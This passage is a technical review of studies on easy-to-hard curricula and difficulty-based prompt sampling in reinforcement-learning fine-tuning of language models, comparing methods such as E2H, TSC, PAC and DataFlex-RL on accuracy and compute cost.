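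Koyluoglu also proves that the total size of a group's advantages is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. This total ranks prompts in the same order as the learnability score p(1 − p), so GRPO already gives more weight to problems the model sometimes solves.

### Two sources of difficulty labels

Either people or a stronger reference model can label difficulty before training. In the MATH benchmark, for example, people rated the problems from 1 to 5. Fixed labels require no extra computation during training, but they may not match how hard the problems are for the model being trained. DeepScaleR's labels come from a stronger model, and Koyluoglu found that they identify only about a third of the prompts that give Qwen3-1.7B no signal. In *AdaCuRL* (2025), a curriculum based on difficulty estimates from the model being trained also worked better than one based on a stronger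 model's estimates.

The other source of difficulty estimates is the current model's success rate, which changes as the model learns. A filter might keep only prompts with success rates between 0.2 and 0.8, one of the settings in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025). But measuring success rates takes extra computation. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, generates answers, discards groups whose answers all receive the same reward, and generates more until the batch is full. In one of Koyluoglu's tests, it had to generate 34,280 answers to train on 16,000.

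*Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that screening large batches this way can take more compute than the training itself. Comparing methods at an equal number of training steps can therefore hide a large difference in compute. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Goldilocks RL* (2026) instead predict which prompts will be useful before the model answers them.

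### Changing only the order

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of order. It compares models trained on synthetic problems in random order with models trained on one difficulty level at a time, for the same number of updates. In one set of arithmetic word problems, the models trained on chains of one to five steps and were tested on chains of up to 18. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on chains of 11 or more steps.

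| Model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 3 | 27 | 28 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44 | 87 | 87 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 69 | 75 | 76 |

Training greatly improved the Llama models' extrapolation, but the order of the problems made almost no difference. Mordig and colleagues found no consistent benefit from easy-to-hard ordering on a second kind of arithmetic problem or on logic puzzles with more characters than in training, and hard-to-easy and mixed schedules did no better. They note that a curriculum might still affect how quickly the models learn.

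Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*. They sorted problems into four difficulty levels, trained each method on 12,800 samples, and tested on a fifth, harder level. Besides Countdown and MATH, they used Blocksworld, where the model plans how to rearrange blocks.

They tried two gradual schedules. E2H-C starts mostly with easy problems and ends mostly with hard ones. E2H-G number the levels 0 to 3 and gives level k a weight of

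$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_t-k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad x_t=3\,(t/T)^{\beta},$$

where t/T is the fraction of training completed. With σ = β = 0.5, halfway through training about 77% of problems come from level 2, 17% from level 3 and 6% from level 1. A smaller β leaves the easy levels sooner.

The table shows the accuracy of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on the harder level. Only the model in the second row trained on that level.

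| Training | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.1 | 8.2 |
| Test level only | 0.0 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Equal mix of four levels | 5.3 | 9.2 | 25.7 |
| One level after another | 0.7 | 12.6 | 25.6 |
| E2H-C | 0.0 | 6.4 | 28.6 |
| E2H-G, best of three settings | 7.3 | 19.2 | 27.6 |

On MATH, training only on the hardest problems left the model worse than before training, much as training on the target alone failed in PointMass. Training on an equal mix of easier levels, without any curriculum, did far better on the same test.

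E2H-C gives the most direct evidence about order, because it trains the model on each level as often as the equal mix does. It did worse than the equal mix on Blocksworld and Countdown and better on MATH. The pattern was the same for a 3B Llama model, which scored 15.8 on MATH with E2H-C and 10.2 with the equal mix. But that model had scored 13.6 before training, so more than half of the difference comes from the equal mix lowering its score.

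E2H-G's gains are harder to attribute to ordering because it also changes the mix of difficulty levels. With σ = β = 0.5, only 1,628 of its 12,800 Blocksworld samples came from the easiest level, compared with 3,200 in the equal mix. Training on the same samples in random order would show whether their order mattered. No single setting of E2H-G beat the equal mix on all three tests. On Blocksworld, the equal mix scores 5.3 in one of the paper's tables and 2.6 in another, and this difference is larger than E2H-G's lead over the higher score.

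A third study supports uniform mixing. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 107-million-parameter model from scratch, so they knew exactly what data it had been trained on. The problems involved people and objects, and varied in the length of the reasoning chain (1 to 10) and the amount of distracting material (six levels). After pretraining the model on the eight easiest combinations, they trained it on 220,000 reinforcement learning tasks under each schedule.

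In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, uniform mixing beat a three-stage easy-to-hard curriculum, which beat a six-stage one. The curricula improved results on harder problems but worsened them on others. Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to forgetting and to having to adapt to each new stage. They ran each schedule only once, so small differences are uncertain. They also suggest that earlier curricula such as E2H did well because the total budget wasn't fixed, but Parashar and colleagues did fix it in their E2H experiments.

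The choice of training problems also mattered. Varying both kinds of difficulty together gave broader gains than varying only one. For three of the four kinds of reasoning, the gain on combinations outside the training set was about 50–70% of the gain inside it. Performance on the fourth, working backwards to a missing event or fact, fell below its level before reinforcement learning. A curriculum that only reorders the same problems can't make up for that.

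### Choosing problems the model sometimes solves

Many recent methods change how often each problem appears, usually favouring those of intermediate difficulty, rather than ordering problems from easy to hard. Koyluoglu's version, TSC, sorts prompts into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. For each bin, it estimates how much rewards vary within a group and tracks the uncertainty of that estimate. To choose a prompt, it draws a random value from each bin's estimate and picks from the bin with the highest draw, so bins with uncertain estimates are still chosen occasionally.

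Koyluoglu compared TSC with uniform sampling in ten batch configurations, tuning the learning rate for both methods in each. Each run had 250 steps, and the largest generated 32,000 answers. On 500 held-out problems from the same pool, Qwen3-1.7B started at 37.5%. Its best result was 42.9% with TSC and 41.6% with uniform sampling. Averaged over all ten configurations, TSC led by only 0.64 points. In one configuration, TSC's lead fell from 2.0 points to 0.5 when Koyluoglu doubled the size of the trainable add-on to the model.

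TSC improved the model mostly by making it more consistent on problems it could already solve. The model solved 15.1% of problems in all 16 attempts with TSC, compared with 14.2% with uniform sampling. The share solved at least once was about the same (75.0% with TSC and 75.5% with uniform sampling), so TSC didn't increase the number of problems the model could solve.

TSC's lead was unrelated to the share of equal-reward groups it removed, but was larger when each batch contained a wider variety of difficulties (a correlation of 0.88). Raising that variety directly helped much less than this correlation predicted, so variety may not be the cause.

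Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC*, provide the strongest result on harder problems. Their method chooses among task categories instead of individual prompts, and scores each category by

$$u=(1+\text{progress})\times\text{average size of the advantages}.$$

Progress is the recent trend in a category's reward divided by the sum of the absolute trends across all categories. A category with an advantage size of 0.4 and progress of 0.75 scores 0.70, which is higher than the score of a category with an advantage size of 0.6 whose reward has stopped rising.

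Researchers trained Qwen2.5 models for 500 steps on three kinds of puzzle, including Countdown, at three levels of difficulty, then tested them on a fourth, harder level. Over three seeds, the 3B model averaged 0.302 with PAC and 0.255 with random sampling. For the 7B model, the scores were 0.369 and 0.331. Two older methods that use only the size of the advantages scored within about 0.01 of random sampling.

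The second experiment mixed mathematics, coding and logic. PAC raised the 7B model's average from 0.435 to 0.517, but nearly all of the gain came from logic puzzles with six characters, one more than in training. The maths average and the coding score barely changed. With a 32B model, the largest gain was on a standard set of 500 MATH problems. Random sampling scored 0.648 there with the 32B model but 0.727 with the 7B model, so the larger model's baseline looks unusually weak.

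Removing problems gives smaller gains. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), training on medium problems beat training on the full pool by 0.5 to 1.0 points for three models, while training only on hard ones did much worse for two of them. Gains on familiar problems also may not carry over to harder ones. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), a model trained on mixed difficulties scored 4.4 points higher on the main test than one trained on easy problems, but 3.0 points lower on a harder, out-of-distribution test. The second difference could be due to chance, since its interval runs from −7.3 to +1.2.

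### Faster learning is a separate result

A curriculum can save training time without producing a model that generalises further. *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports that favouring problems of intermediate difficulty makes training two to six times faster with no loss of accuracy. This result is about speed, and the paper carries a notice from September 2025 that its results may change because of an issue under investigation.

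PAC was also faster, matching the final score of one of the older methods after 143 steps instead of 227 with the 7B model. TSC needed fewer answers than uniform sampling to reach some scores, but more to reach others. Uniform sampling reached 40% accuracy with 4,000 answers, while TSC needed 8,000, but only TSC passed 42%. On a coding task, TSC matched uniform sampling's best score with 16,000 answers instead of 25,600.

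These figures exclude the answers needed to label problems by difficulty for TSC. Sorting the maths pool into bins took 303,760 answers, more than nine times as many as the largest training run. A laboratory that trains many models on one pool could reuse some of that work, but for a single run, uniform sampling would require far fewer answers.

### Tests on other kinds of problem

The broadest comparison, *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found no clear benefit. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 maths, logic and science prompts for 300 steps, with 12 seeds per method. The 12 benchmarks included problem types that weren't in the training set. For example, all the logic training used puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, but the tests also covered tracking objects and working out who owns what from clues.

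Uniform sampling raised the average score from 42.0 to 49.8. Eight rules for selecting or reweighting answers produced scores between 0.9 points lower and 0.1 points higher than uniform sampling, and every 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. The rule that kept only prompts with success rates between 0.2 and 0.8 scored 2.5 points higher than uniform sampling on one unfamiliar kind of logic puzzle and 1.8 points lower on another. Three methods that adjusted the balance between subjects scored 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than a fixed balance, which could also be due to chance.

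Other curricula could still help. The selection rules discarded answers after the model had written them and didn't replace them, so the model generated just as many answers but had fewer to learn from. DAPO instead refills its batches, and TSC avoids many unhelpful prompts before the model answers them.

TSC's results on problems outside its training pool are modest. In the two configurations where it had its largest lead on held-out problems (about 2 points), it led by about 1 point on MATH problems. After training on code, it scored slightly higher on one outside benchmark and slightly lower on another, but these differences were within the spread between seeds.

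None of these comparisons tested whether training with a curriculum in one domain, such as mathematics, helped a model in another, such as coding. Most of the evidence on wider generalisation comes from testing models with at most 32 billion parameters on harder versions of their training tasks. Even within familiar domains, the choice of benchmarks can change which method ranks best. Liang and colleagues ranked nine training methods on six benchmarks, five of them in mathematics, and found that this ranking correlated negatively (−0.33) with the ranking on all 12 benchmarks.
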